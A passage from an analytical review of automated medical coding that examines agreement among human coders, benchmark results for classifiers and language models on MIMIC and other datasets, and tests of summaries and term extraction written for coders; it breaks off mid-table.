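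The gap is an association, and it has at least two possible explanations besides unclear summaries causing coding errors. First, patients whose illness never became clear probably get vaguer summaries and are also harder to code. The researchers had no measure of how complicated each case was, and they tested one factor at a time without adjusting for the others. Second, the reviewers who set the reference codes also worked from the discharge summary, so if it lacked a clear diagnosis, the "correct" code was itself a matter of interpretation. The researchers did not measure how often the reviewers agreed.

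Records with incomplete summaries contained 32 of the 105 errors. Even if the incomplete summaries caused the whole gap in accuracy between these records and the others, completing them would have raised overall accuracy only from 76.4% to about 81%, well short of the ministry's target.

The Malaysian study may have found quick coding more accurate because simple cases are quick to code, and Azzeri and colleagues say they could not separate speed from simplicity. In England, the auditors worried that tight deadlines caused errors. Twelve of the 50 trusts finished coding within two or three days, before some test results could have come back. I would not take the Malaysian finding as a reason to hurry coders.

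The comparison between coders with and without degrees does not show that training and experience are unimportant. Only four coders had worked on the 445 records, and their training had been fairly similar.

### How often two people agree

An audit treats the auditor's code as correct, but the auditor can be wrong too. One way to see how much this matters is to give the same text to two people and count how often they choose the same code.

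Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, studied the coding of diagnoses listed in 100 outpatient letters from a rheumatology department in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists each coded a share of the 708 lines of diagnoses, and 291 lines went to both without their knowledge. They used SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary much finer-grained than ICD-10, with over 100,000 codes for diagnoses and other findings. Commercial software also coded the lines.

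The two doctors chose exactly the same codes for 73% of the lines. They agreed on 82% of lines that needed one code, but on only 8% of lines that needed several. Many of the differences were small, and in 90% of cases their choices were within two steps of each other in the SNOMED CT hierarchy.

A panel then agreed on the correct codes for 102 of the diagnoses. The doctors chose exactly the same code as the panel 78% of the time on average, and the software did so 62% of the time. The panel accepted 98% of the doctors' answers and 88% of the software's as capturing the meaning well enough. The software misread "RAD" as reactive airway disease in a note about a blocked heart artery, where it referred to the artery. For "mild colitis", the software chose colitis, while a doctor chose disorder of the colon, which the panel rejected as too general.

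The comparison favours the doctors, because both sat on the panel, whose members could see the doctors' codes. The doctors were not trained coders, and they saw each line without the rest of the letter. Coders working with ICD-10 and a full record might agree more often, because ICD-10 has fewer near-synonyms, or less often, because they would also have to decide which conditions to report.

### Human codes as a yardstick

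These error rates affect how to read any test that scores a model against human codes. If the invented patient's coder had missed the kidney injury, a model that found all four correct codes would score an F1 of 0.86, while a model that also missed it would score a perfect 1.

Human coders face the same penalty. In Salford, the better of the two doctors matched the panel 82% of the time, but would have scored 73% if the other doctor's codes had been the standard. Dong and colleagues and Del-Pinto and colleagues warn that the reference codes in MIMIC-III, the older version of the Boston hospital collection, may leave out many conditions that the records support.

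A study published in the *International Journal of Obesity* in July 2026 used both kinds of yardstick. *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026), an article on the coders' trade site HCC Buddy, reports that the researchers had a language model judge from 350 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries whether each patient had type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, high blood fats or sleep apnoea. Measured against the billing codes, the model's F1 ranged from 0.815 to 0.948.

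The researchers also reviewed all 350 summaries by hand. The model agreed with this review in 96% to 97% of summaries for three of the conditions and in 86% for high blood fats. These percentages measure accuracy, which, unlike F1, gives credit for correctly saying that a condition is absent, so comparing them with the F1 scores can't show that the model did better under one standard than the other.

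The manual review is still the fairer test of how well the model reads, because the reviewers and the model had the same text, while the hospital's coders could have used other documents. If a doctor had recorded sleep apnoea only in an admission note, the comparison with the hospital's codes would have marked the model wrong for missing a condition its text did not mention. HCC Buddy raises a different objection, that a model that reproduces the codes on a claim will also reproduce the unjustified ones. Neither comparison tested whether the conditions met the rules for reporting, and the researchers called for validation by clinical experts before any practical use.

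When a model and a coder disagree, either may be right, and a Danish model has found diagnoses that coders had missed. To find out which is right, someone has to check the record, preferably without knowing which code came from the model. Checking only the disagreements misses the errors that the coder and the model have in common. A model trained on past codes is likely to reproduce some of its coders' habits, including leaving out conditions that they tend to omit.

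## How well language models assign codes: benchmark tests

In a benchmark test, a model assigns codes to a fixed set of clinical documents, and researchers score them against reference codes. Most published tests of coding use MIMIC, where the reference codes are usually the ones the Boston hospital billed. Researchers can run such a test cheaply and repeat it with every new method. F1 scores range from almost 0 to above 70 out of 100, and much of that variation comes from the design of the test. The F1 scores below are micro-averaged and out of 100 unless stated otherwise.

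### Classifiers that score every code

New methods are usually compared against PLM-ICD, a classifier from 2022. It gives every code on its list a score between 0 and 1 rather than generating text. It first splits the discharge summary into chunks, because the type of language model it uses can handle only 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. That model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.

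The next step, label-wise attention, happens separately for each code. The classifier gives every token a weight for that code, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified form, with h_i for the vector of token i and q_c for a vector learned for code c, the calculation is:

- weight of token i for code c: a_ci = exp(q_c · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q_c · h_j)
- weighted average of the text for code c: v_c = Σ_i a_ci h_i
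- score of code c: p_c = σ(w_c · v_c + b_c)

The classifier also learns w_c and b_c for each code, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the invented pneumonia patient, the weights for N17.9 should be largest on "acute kidney injury" in the specialist's note, and those for J18.9 on "pneumonia". The classifier then assigns every code whose score passes a threshold.

Researchers train the classifier on stays that coders have already coded, adjusting its weights until its scores fit the coders' choices. It therefore learns poor weights for codes with few past examples and cannot assign codes with none, which is a practical problem when the code set changes every year.

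Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, retrained PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. It scored 73.5 when choosing among the 50 most common codes and 59.6 when choosing from a much longer list.

Label-wise attention may explain much of this strength. In *Code Like Humans*, Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to write out codes from a list of 50, and it scored 40. When they replaced the part that writes text with label-wise attention, the model scored 71, matching PLM-ICD.

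### Asking a general model for codes

The simplest way to use a chatbot-style model is to give it the discharge summary, ask it to list the codes, and have a program extract them from the reply. Such models gained a poor reputation for coding in 2024, when Soroush and colleagues published *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. Wang and colleagues cite it as finding that the models often returned invalid or invented codes and seldom the exact one. Kwan responded the same year with *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*.

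In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen general models on short outpatient notes that doctors had written from simulated consultations. Two experts coded each note. With a one-line instruction, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43.0, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 35.3, and a small Mistral model scored 0.9. PLM-ICD, which was trained on hospital inpatient records, scored 24.8.

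Scores varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Detailed guidance and a request to reason step by step raised the score of an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6, but lowered that of a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 41.6 to 27.2. A prompted model's low score may therefore be due to a poor prompt.

Many wrong answers were close to the right code in the ICD-10-CM tree. When Yuan and colleagues accepted codes that matched the right one two levels up, the best model's score rose from 43.0 to 53.8. They present this as the more informative measure, but it counts some serious mistakes as correct. In their example of a near miss, I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) replaces I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure), which wrongly adds heart failure to the patient's record.

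### Looking codes up before choosing

General models often identify the disease a note describes but get its code wrong. One remedy is to have the model guess a code, have a program fetch similar codes from the official lists, and ask the model to choose among them. If the model proposed N18.31 for the invented patient, the program would also fetch N18.30 and N18.32 with their titles, and the words "stage 3b" in the record would identify N18.32 as the correct one.

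In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, this raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by up to 16 points. For each guess, the program fetched between a few and a few dozen codes, at most about 0.5% of the full list. Fetching more codes makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also adds more plausible wrong ones.

A model can also work down the code hierarchy, picking the chapters that fit the note, then the categories within them, and so on to a complete code. If it misses the right chapter or category, it cannot reach the correct code. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that "sepsis" occurs 39 times in ICD-10-CM, spread over several chapters, so a model starting from the top may be unable to tell which chapters to pick.

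The last steps down the tree are also harder than the first. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, cite a two-stage model that scored 69.0 on three-character categories and 58.4 on complete codes. (They print the micro- and macro-averaged labels the wrong way round, judging by the size of the numbers.)

Injuries are especially hard for this method because the American rules can require one code for the injury, others for its cause and place, and a seventh character on some codes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, a September 2026 paper, therefore uses a special test set of 153 notes with injury or external-cause codes, where a model has to find several codes that agree with each other.

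Code Like Humans imitates a human coder's routine with four agents, which are separate calls to the same language model with different instructions. The evidence extractor picks out phrases that might justify a code. A search program then finds the ten closest terms in the Alphabetic Index for each phrase, and the index navigator chooses among them. The tabular validator checks the resulting codes against the code hierarchy and the relevant chapter of the guidelines. The code reconciler then removes codes that exclude one another and puts the rest in order. When the rules change, a hospital can substitute the new index and guidelines without retraining anything.

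Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on MDACE, a set of 302 intensive care stays and some other charts from MIMIC-III. Professional coders had recoded these charts and marked the text that supported their codes. With about 1,000 codes to choose from, the version using the largest model scored 43, against 48 for PLM-ICD. Its macro-averaged score was higher, 28 against 25, which means it did relatively well on rare codes. A Llama model that was simply given the list of possible codes scored 28. When a mid-sized version of the system had to choose among all 70,000 codes, its score fell from 38 to 32.

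Most of the missing codes were lost early. The evidence extractor's phrases led to 62% of the reference codes, and later steps cut this to 47% while raising precision from 6% to 40%. The extractor tended to miss abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), facts about the patient such as "quit smoking", drug names, and mentions of depression or anxiety. For cancers and injuries, the search often failed to find the right index term even when given the phrase a human expert had marked.

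The system and PLM-ICD each reproduced the complete set of codes for 2% of records. Motzfeldt and colleagues, most of whom work for Corti, which sells coding software, concluded that neither approach was ready to replace coders and that developers should aim to assist coders instead.

### Training a general model to code

Developers can train a general model further on coded records instead of giving it better instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it discharge summaries paired with the correct lists of codes, and it learns to predict each list token by token. Even a few examples can help. Yuan and colleagues raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 40.6 to 56.9 by fine-tuning it on 67 notes to write each code followed by its description. When they trained it to write codes alone, it scored zero.

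Hospitals can rarely share real records for training language models. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic records instead.

Token-by-token training rewards a model for imitating the list, although what counts is how many codes are right. Reinforcement learning addresses this by scoring whole answers. Wang and colleagues had the model write several lists for the same summary, and a program calculated the F1 score r_j of each list j. The program then compared each list with the rest of its group:

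A_j = (r_j − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes lists with a positive A_j more likely and lists with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model wrote three lists for the invented patient. The first has all four correct codes (F1 of 1), the second omits the kidney injury (0.86), and the third is the five-code list with false sepsis and fever codes (0.67). The mean F1 is 0.84, so training would strongly encourage the first list, slightly encourage the second and discourage the third. The reward is based on F1 and, like F1, does not reflect payment.

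In a further stage, Wang and colleagues collected the codes the model kept missing and gave it some of them as hints during training, but not during the test. The table shows their results on MIMIC-IV for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Method | 50 most common codes | Long list | Long list, macro-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
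| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| With reinforcement learning and hints | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |

Training closed nearly all of a very large gap, and writing codes as text was not a major handicap. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Llama result that Motzfeldt and colleagues report in *Code Like Humans*. After fine-tuning, even Wang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 69 on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, against 40 for the Llama model. *Code Like Humans* used only 7,500 training examples, which may explain the Llama model's lower score.

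The near-zero scores for prompting are weak evidence about large commercial models. Small models often put their codes in the wrong format, and the program then counted none of them. Wang and colleagues tested only two small models and acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

### Fifty codes or fifteen thousand

The table also shows how much easier it is to assign codes from a short list. Gan and colleagues found that the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III made up 34% of all the codes the hospital assigned, and no stay had all its codes among them. Even the 800 most common codes fully covered only 20% of stays. Yet of the 25 studies they examined, eight reported results only for the top 50 codes, and four more used top-50 results to support their claims.

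A short list can also change which method looks best. In one comparison that Gan and colleagues cite, a simple neural network scored higher than a newer model on the top 50 codes but lower on the full list. A hospital choosing software by its top-50 score could therefore buy the worse product.

*Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025) also used only the ten most frequent codes, comparing models on 1,500 MIMIC-IV summaries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, but that is little evidence of how well it would assign the thousands of other codes a coder might need.

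HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* (2026) describes a July 2026 preprint in which the same system scored 70.9 on 50 codes and 52.7 on a longer list of 15,761. On the longer list, it beat the strongest "flat" baseline, which ignores the code hierarchy, by 4.4 points in micro-averaged F1 and 15.7 points in macro-averaged F1.

Most of the difficulty is in rare codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* (October 2026) breaks down the scores of a very small Qwen model on MIMIC-IV by how often each code appeared in the training data. The model writes codes in a new form, which the paper calls semantic IDs, and it scored higher than an otherwise similar model that writes ordinary codes.

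| Times the code appears in training | Number of codes | Ordinary codes | Semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| 101–500 | 887 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

About 70% of the codes are in the bottom row, where the model was almost always wrong. A random sample of stays hides this because common codes dominate it. The September paper on agents therefore sorted notes into three bands by the rarest code in each note and drew 50 notes from each band.

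Even a "full" code list often leaves out the rarest codes. Wang and colleagues, like many researchers, removed every code with fewer than ten training examples. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), whose tests include codes with one to ten examples, reports a micro-averaged score of 60.0 and a macro-averaged score of 10.8 on MIMIC-IV. PLM-ICD's higher macro-averaged score of 23.7 in Wang and colleagues' test comes from an easier list. The best micro-averaged scores of 2026 are about the same as PLM-ICD's earlier ones.

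### The newest general models

Most published tests use models that are much older or smaller than those on sale in December 2026. The most recent commercial models with scores on the complete American code list seem to be GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Symphony for Medical Coding* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) tested them in March against Corti's own product, Symphony, which builds on the *Code Like Humans* design. The same three companies have since released newer models.

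The table gives F1 scores on the outpatient notes from simulated consultations and on MDACE, plus precision and recall on MDACE. Each figure is the average of five runs. "Tools" means access to coding references.

| System | Outpatient notes, F1 | MDACE, F1 | MDACE, precision | MDACE, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no tools | 54.0 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4, tools | 48.4 | 49.9 | 45.1 | 56.0 |
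| Claude Opus 4.6, no tools | 47.6 | not tested | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tools | 59.0 | not tested | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools | 45.2 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 60.0 |
| *Code Like Humans* | 57.2 | 38.5 | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Symphony | 64.1 | 55.0 | 49.6 | 61.8 |

General models had become far better than their 2024 reputation. Choosing from the whole code list, with no training on coded records and no lookup, GPT-5.4 found two-thirds of the MDACE codes. But more than half of the codes it assigned did not match the reference, and a coder would have to remove them. Symphony scored only three points higher than GPT-5.4 on the same records. Tools improved Claude's results and slightly worsened GPT-5.4's, so the 2024 claim that models need only tools was too simple.

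Corti designed and ran the test, and it sells Symphony, the system that won. The paper also has some small errors. For example, Symphony's score on the shorter MDACE list is 62 in the table but 58 in the text. The comparison on that list also favours Symphony, because Corti gave it all the notes from each stay together, while the rival scores came from earlier papers, and previous work on MDACE had scored notes one at a time. Corti never tested Claude on real records because it could not get a version that met American health privacy rules.

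On Corti's private records from an American emergency department, Symphony scored 44.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 42.5. On neurology notes from the British NHS, which use a different code set, Symphony scored 32.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 18.1. Corti attributes some of Symphony's errors on the NHS notes to coders choosing broad codes where the text supports more precise ones.

### A model trained on 1.8 million patients

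In *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) in Copenhagen trained a close relative of PLM-ICD on 5.8 million records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark from 2006 to 2016, far more data than MIMIC offers. The records cover every specialty except adult psychiatry and include notes, drugs and laboratory results. Two of the researchers work for Corti.

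On 270,000 other patients, the model scored 71.8. Its ten highest-scoring codes included 95.5% of those that hospital staff had assigned. More training data helped. A version trained on 50,000 patients scored 59.9, and its macro-averaged score was 25.6, compared with 47.3 for the model trained on more patients. Scores varied by specialty, from 91 in clinical neurophysiology, where patients arrive with a specific question, to 53 in child and adolescent psychiatry.

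These figures are for three-character categories such as J18. On complete codes, a model trained on 1 million patients scored lower, with an F1 of 54.6 and top-10 recall of 86.0%. The Danish records have about two codes each, against about 14 in MIMIC, so a list of ten can much more easily include them all. The researchers excluded records that had no discharge summary or had notes longer than 10,000 characters, which probably removed many of the longest and most complicated stays.

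The model and the staff chose exactly the same set of categories for 54.6% of records, and the researchers say that coding could be automated for about half of cases, with human review. A hospital would have to know in advance which half, and the researchers did not test a rule for identifying them. A record can also count as a match when the model and the staff both missed the same diagnosis.

The model did badly on codes that usually appear as secondary diagnoses, so the researchers studied three groups of them. At the usual threshold, it found only 21.3% of the 389 records that staff had coded for suicidal behaviour or self-harm. The model based its scores on relevant text, but the scores were low, probably because staff had often left these codes off similar records in the training data.

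Lowering the thresholds brought out thousands of uncoded cases.

| Condition | Share of coded cases found, usual threshold | Share found, lower threshold | Extra uncoded cases flagged | Judged correct, of 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related behaviour | 21.3% | 64.5% | 917 | 86% |
| Overweight and obesity | 52.8% | 78.6% | 6,551 | 76% |
| High blood pressure | 61.3% | 86.0% | 25,529 | 74% with an explicit mention |

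This is good evidence that Danish staff had undercoded these conditions. Danish hospitals have little reason to code thoroughly, since payment depends mainly on the primary diagnosis and procedures, and the suicide-related codes don't affect it at all. The exact percentages are less certain. Each comes from a sample of 50 records, so it could be off by about ten points either way, and the paper's introduction gives a lower range than its results do. The reviewers saw which words had influenced the model, so they were not judging the records independently. Also, a condition mentioned explicitly in a record isn't always reportable.

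Software like this could help an auditor find omissions, but at the lower thresholds a person would have to check its output. About one in seven flagged suicide cases was wrong, including some where the notes recorded that the patient had not attempted suicide. Such a false code could stay in a patient's record for years.

The model also picked up local habits. It gave the heart failure code a low score in 1,312 of the 7,454 records that had been assigned it. The researchers read 50 of these 1,312 records and found no clear evidence of heart failure in 62%. Either the evidence was in a document they did not have, or the code was wrong. In other records with thin documentation, the model based codes on administrative details in the note, without clinical evidence.

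### Eight recommendations and the limits of MIMIC

Gan and colleagues, who reviewed the field mainly through MIMIC, make eight recommendations, including the warning against top-50 tests. Several of the others concern misleading scores. Researchers often report AUC-ROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random stay that has the code than to a random stay that lacks it. This measure makes models look better than they are when a code is rare. If 10 stays out of 10,000 have a code and the model ranks 100 wrong stays above them, its AUC-ROC is about 99%, but a coder would have to check 110 stays to find all ten. PLM-ICD scored above 95% on AUC-ROC and below 70% on mean average precision, which does penalise such false alarms.

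Gan and colleagues also want models scored with the measures that auditors use for human coders. The exact match rate is the share of stays given all the correct codes and no others. The Jaccard score compares two lists of codes, dividing the number on both by the number on either. None of six leading classifiers exceeded an exact match rate of 1.1% on MIMIC, while human coders reached 54% in a British study of 50 episodes. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV was 42%, which Gan and colleagues compare with the 83% median accuracy of British coders. The comparison is rough because the British studies used several definitions of accuracy and mostly covered easier cases than intensive care.

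Later researchers have followed this advice unevenly.

| Recommendation | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Don't validate a method on the top 50 codes alone | Wang and colleagues report both lists; others still use only common codes |
| Report scores that don't depend on one threshold | The Danish study does; models that write codes as text give no score to set a threshold on |
| Report precision–recall measures beside AUC-ROC | The Danish study reports mean average precision |
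| Report exact match and Jaccard scores | *Code Like Humans* and the Danish study report exact match; the Symphony paper reports neither |
| Find the kinds of stay that software can code alone | The Danish study estimates their share but gives no way to identify them |
| Build public data from other kinds of care | Yuan and colleagues released 207 outpatient notes; the Danish and Corti records are private |
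| Use MIMIC to develop code suggestion and auditing tools | Most of these papers still test full assignment |
| Score the order of the codes | *Code Like Humans* orders its codes, but its F1 score ignores the order |

MIMIC's limits are harder to fix than the choice of score. Its patients come from one hospital's intensive care and emergency departments, so they are sicker than most. More than half of MIMIC-IV stays have at least six different three-character codes, and only about 1% have just one. MIMIC-IV also contains fewer than a fifth of the American diagnosis and procedure codes. Software might do much better on the simple day visits that fill many coders' lists, but researchers cannot test this with MIMIC.

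Most tests also give the model only the discharge summary, although the reference codes may rest on other documents. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) found that the list of discharge diagnoses in MIMIC-III summaries was not enough to code a stay fully. Corti found that a single type of note in MDACE often lacked support for the codes, so it joined all the notes for each stay.

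A model trained on MIMIC also learns how that one hospital codes, which helps it on MIMIC but perhaps nowhere else. PLM-ICD's score of 24.8 on Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes suggests this. Motzfeldt and colleagues warn that PLM-ICD had the same advantage in their comparison, because the test records came from the hospital whose records it was trained on. A hospital considering a product would learn more by running it on a few hundred of the hospital's own recent stays and having an expert coder check the results than from any MIMIC score.

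## Why coders are given summaries, and how coding summaries have been tested

Because language models still get many codes wrong, some researchers use them only to summarise the record of a hospital stay, and a coder reads the summary and chooses the codes. Dong and colleagues describe manual coding as analysing the text, summarising it and classifying it into codes, so the model would take over the summarising that coders now do in their heads.

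### Long and repetitive records

A long or complicated stay can produce hundreds of notes, according to *What's in a Summary?* (2021). Much of their text repeats earlier text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the writers had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and taken 36% from templates. A coder who wants to know whether the doctors still suspected a disease on the last day has to work out which mentions are new.

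Coders in Taiwan spend an average of 22 minutes on an inpatient record, an estimate that *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) attributes to Linkou Chang Gung Memorial Hospital. The paper estimates that each coder there has more than 27 full days of work a month, which exceeds the number of working days in most months. Motzfeldt and colleagues give about 30 minutes for an inpatient case. Both times are far longer than the seven or eight minutes usually quoted for Scotland.

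A summary would shorten only the reading, and neither figure separates reading from looking up codes and checking rules. Looking up codes may take a large share of the time. According to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, American coders reported taking about 69% longer after the country moved to ICD-10-CM, which mainly changed the codes rather than the patients' notes. Some of the extra time may have been spent searching the notes for details the new codes required.

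### The 10% estimate

Papers on coding software often repeat that only about 10% of the text in a note matters for coding. The figure comes from *Automatic ICD Coding via Interactive Shared Representation Networks with Self-distillation Mechanism* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on building a coding classifier. The researchers picked 20 MIMIC-III notes at random, highlighted the essential words by hand and found that these made up about 10% of a note on average. In their footnote on the method, they don't say who did the highlighting, what made a word essential or whether a second person agreed.

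The notes were probably discharge summaries, since Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier on those. In that case, the 10% is a share of a single document, measured in intensive care patients at one hospital. *A Novel ICD Coding Method Based on Associated and Hierarchical Code Description* (2024) repeats it as a share of the words in a note. *Harmonising the Clinical Melody* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports it as a share of the whole electronic record, which Zhou and colleagues never measured. The share for a whole record is probably lower, because records contain so much repeated text.

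Even if the figure were reliable, it would not follow that a summary can safely drop the other 90%. In the invented pneumonia patient's record, the day-two note ruling out sepsis produces no code, so a person highlighting the words behind the codes might skip it. But the coder needs that note to avoid coding sepsis by mistake.

### What a coder needs that the next clinician doesn't

According to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), the hospital course in a discharge summary describes for the next clinicians what the hospital did, why, and what should happen next. A good one is short. Researchers have also designed their software to write short summaries, and *What's in a Summary?* defines the task as summarising the stay "faithfully and concisely".

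For the invented patient, a family doctor might be well served by two sentences: she had pneumonia, recovered on antibiotics, and should have her kidney function checked in a week. A coder would need something more like this:

- Pneumonia on chest X-ray, present on admission; no organism identified.
- Acute kidney injury, documented by the kidney specialist on day three, not present on admission; treated with fluids and daily blood tests.
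- Type 2 diabetes; chronic kidney disease, stage 3b.
- Sepsis suspected in the emergency department and ruled out by the attending physician on day two.

The coder's summary keeps the stage of the disease, the date and author of each diagnosis, and any suspected diagnosis that was later dropped. It must also keep the doctors' exact level of certainty, because coders in England treat "probable" pneumonia and "possible" pneumonia differently. Language models often turn such hedges into definite statements when they summarise, according to HCC Buddy's *AI summaries often drop a note's diagnostic hedges* (2026), which describes a preprint from June.

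Developers can train a model to summarise for a particular use. *RASPER* (2026) rewarded a model for writing summaries of discharge notes that helped a second program predict patients' outcomes. The program predicted better from these summaries than from the full notes or a GPT model's generic summaries. For coding, developers could reward summaries from which a program recovers the right codes. Like other models trained on past codes, the model would also learn the coders' omissions.

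### Thirty summaries and one reader

Bi and colleagues, at the University of New South Wales, seem to have run the only published test of machine-written summaries meant for coders. They argued that existing hospital-course summaries, which are a few sentences long, contain too little information for coding. They concluded from earlier research and interviews with five clinical coders that discharge summaries were the most informative documents for coding.

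They then built 33,255 training and test pairs from MIMIC-III. Each pair matched an input with the hospital course a doctor had written, which served as the model answer. The input combined extracts from the daily notes in date order, such as the "assessment and plan" sections, with parts of the discharge summary itself, including the history of the illness, the major procedures and the discharge diagnosis.

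Bi and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 85% of the pairs: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral Instruct (7 billion) and BioMistral (7 billion). BioMistral is a version of Mistral with extra training on medical papers. To save computing power, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters and stored the rest in compressed form. The prompt asked for a "concise" summary, although the project aimed to make summaries more complete.

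The first round of scoring was automatic. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the doctor's version, and BERTScore compares the two texts as vectors. Fine-tuning raised the three models' scores, especially on ROUGE, and brought them close together. Bi and colleagues didn't trust these measures, and gave an example in which the doctor's text describes a patient whose heart tracing showed a heart attack. A summary that changed the heart attack to a stroke scored 0.833 on one version of ROUGE, while a correct summary in different words scored 0.565.

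They therefore devised the Clinical Hospital Course Summary Assessment (CHoCoSA), which draws on the interviews and puts accuracy and completeness ahead of brevity. A reader divides the summary into six parts and scores each 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for incomplete or partly correct, or 1 for complete and correct. One reader with a clinical background scored the three models' summaries of 30 randomly chosen stays.

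| Part of the summary | What it should contain | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Admission reason | Symptoms, initial diagnosis, planned or emergency | Well |
| History of present illness | Age, sex, past conditions, intensive care course | Well |
| Medical assessment | Tests, their results and the patient's response | Poorly, all three models |
| Health intervention | Operations and drugs, with the reason for each | Mistral Instruct best; others sometimes left it out |
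| Diagnosis | Primary and secondary diagnoses | BioMistral much the worst; Mistral Instruct best |
| Discharge information | Condition on leaving and destination | Relatively poorly, all three models |

Bi and colleagues blame the data for the weak medical assessments. MIMIC-III has detailed notes from intensive care but much less from the rest of the stay. The doctors who wrote the hospital courses knew about the whole stay, so their text contains facts that are missing from the input. A model trained on such pairs has to write statements without a source, and Bi and colleagues think this made the models more likely to invent or omit things. The reason for admission and the history were easier, because nearly every patient had an admission note and doctors often copy from it into the hospital course.

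Bi and colleagues give the example of a patient who had a heart valve replaced. The doctor's hospital course mentions a possible pneumonia, fluid around both lungs, anaemia, a falling platelet count and a fever. The extracts they print from the three models' summaries mention only the operation and a smooth recovery. Several of the missing findings are the kind that can be coded as secondary diagnoses.

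Missing data is a weaker explanation for the dropped diagnoses, because the input included the discharge diagnosis and the major procedures. Bi and colleagues point instead to how the models handled long, detailed admission histories. Llama 3 and BioMistral sometimes copied from the history and wrote little else, leaving out the diagnosis and treatment. Mistral Instruct used more of the input and paraphrased it.

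CHoCoSA is also a coarse measure for coding. In one example, the doctor listed aspiration pneumonia, heart failure and several other conditions. The model's version, as printed, has "respiratory distress" and no heart failure. It scored 0.5 because it was judged to cover the primary diagnoses and miss some secondary ones. A coder would see a symptom in place of a disease, which could change the principal diagnosis and the payment. A summary that left out only a minor condition would also score 0.5.

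The reader judged the summaries partly against the doctor's hospital course, which may be incomplete. If the invented patient's stay had been in the test, a summary that left out her kidney injury would have matched the doctor's text. Nobody scored the summaries a second time, so agreement couldn't be measured, and 30 stays are too few to rank three similar models. Most importantly, no coder assigned codes from the summaries, so the test can't show whether they would have saved time or changed the codes.

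Bi and colleagues call the metric a proof of concept and recommend the summaries only as an aid. Newer models would probably do better because they can read more text at once. BioMistral could originally read only 2,048 tokens and the other two models about 8,000, while Cahoon and colleagues gave their models up to a million in 2026. A better model would still lack the facts missing from MIMIC-III, so a repeat of the test would need complete hospital records. It would also need coders to work from the summaries.

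### Extracted terms and highlighted passages

Another way to cut down the reading is to extract the medical terms from discharge summaries and discard the rest, as Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) did in *Less is More*. One model marks each term and labels it as a disorder, abnormal finding, normal finding, procedure, medication, or health context (such as allergies or social circumstances). A second model classifies each condition as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, or someone else's, such as a parent's. The program then deletes normal findings and anything absent or hypothetical, labels uncertain conditions "Possible", and lists what remains in the original order under the original headings.

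Douglas and colleagues trained a model closely related to PLM-ICD on full MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and again on the extracted terms alone. They also tried keeping only some types of term. The table gives the micro-averaged F1 scores out of 100, calculated from the differences they report.

| Text given to the classifier | Median words | Share of full text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discharge summary | 1,627 | 100% | 59.6 |
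| All extracted terms | 353 | 22% | 58.8 |
| Disorders, procedures, abnormal findings | 241 | 15% | 55.2 |
| Disorders, procedures, health context | 173 | 11% | 55.3 |
| Disorders, procedures, medications | 160 | 10% | 53.3 |
| Disorders and procedures | 112 | 7% | 52.1 |

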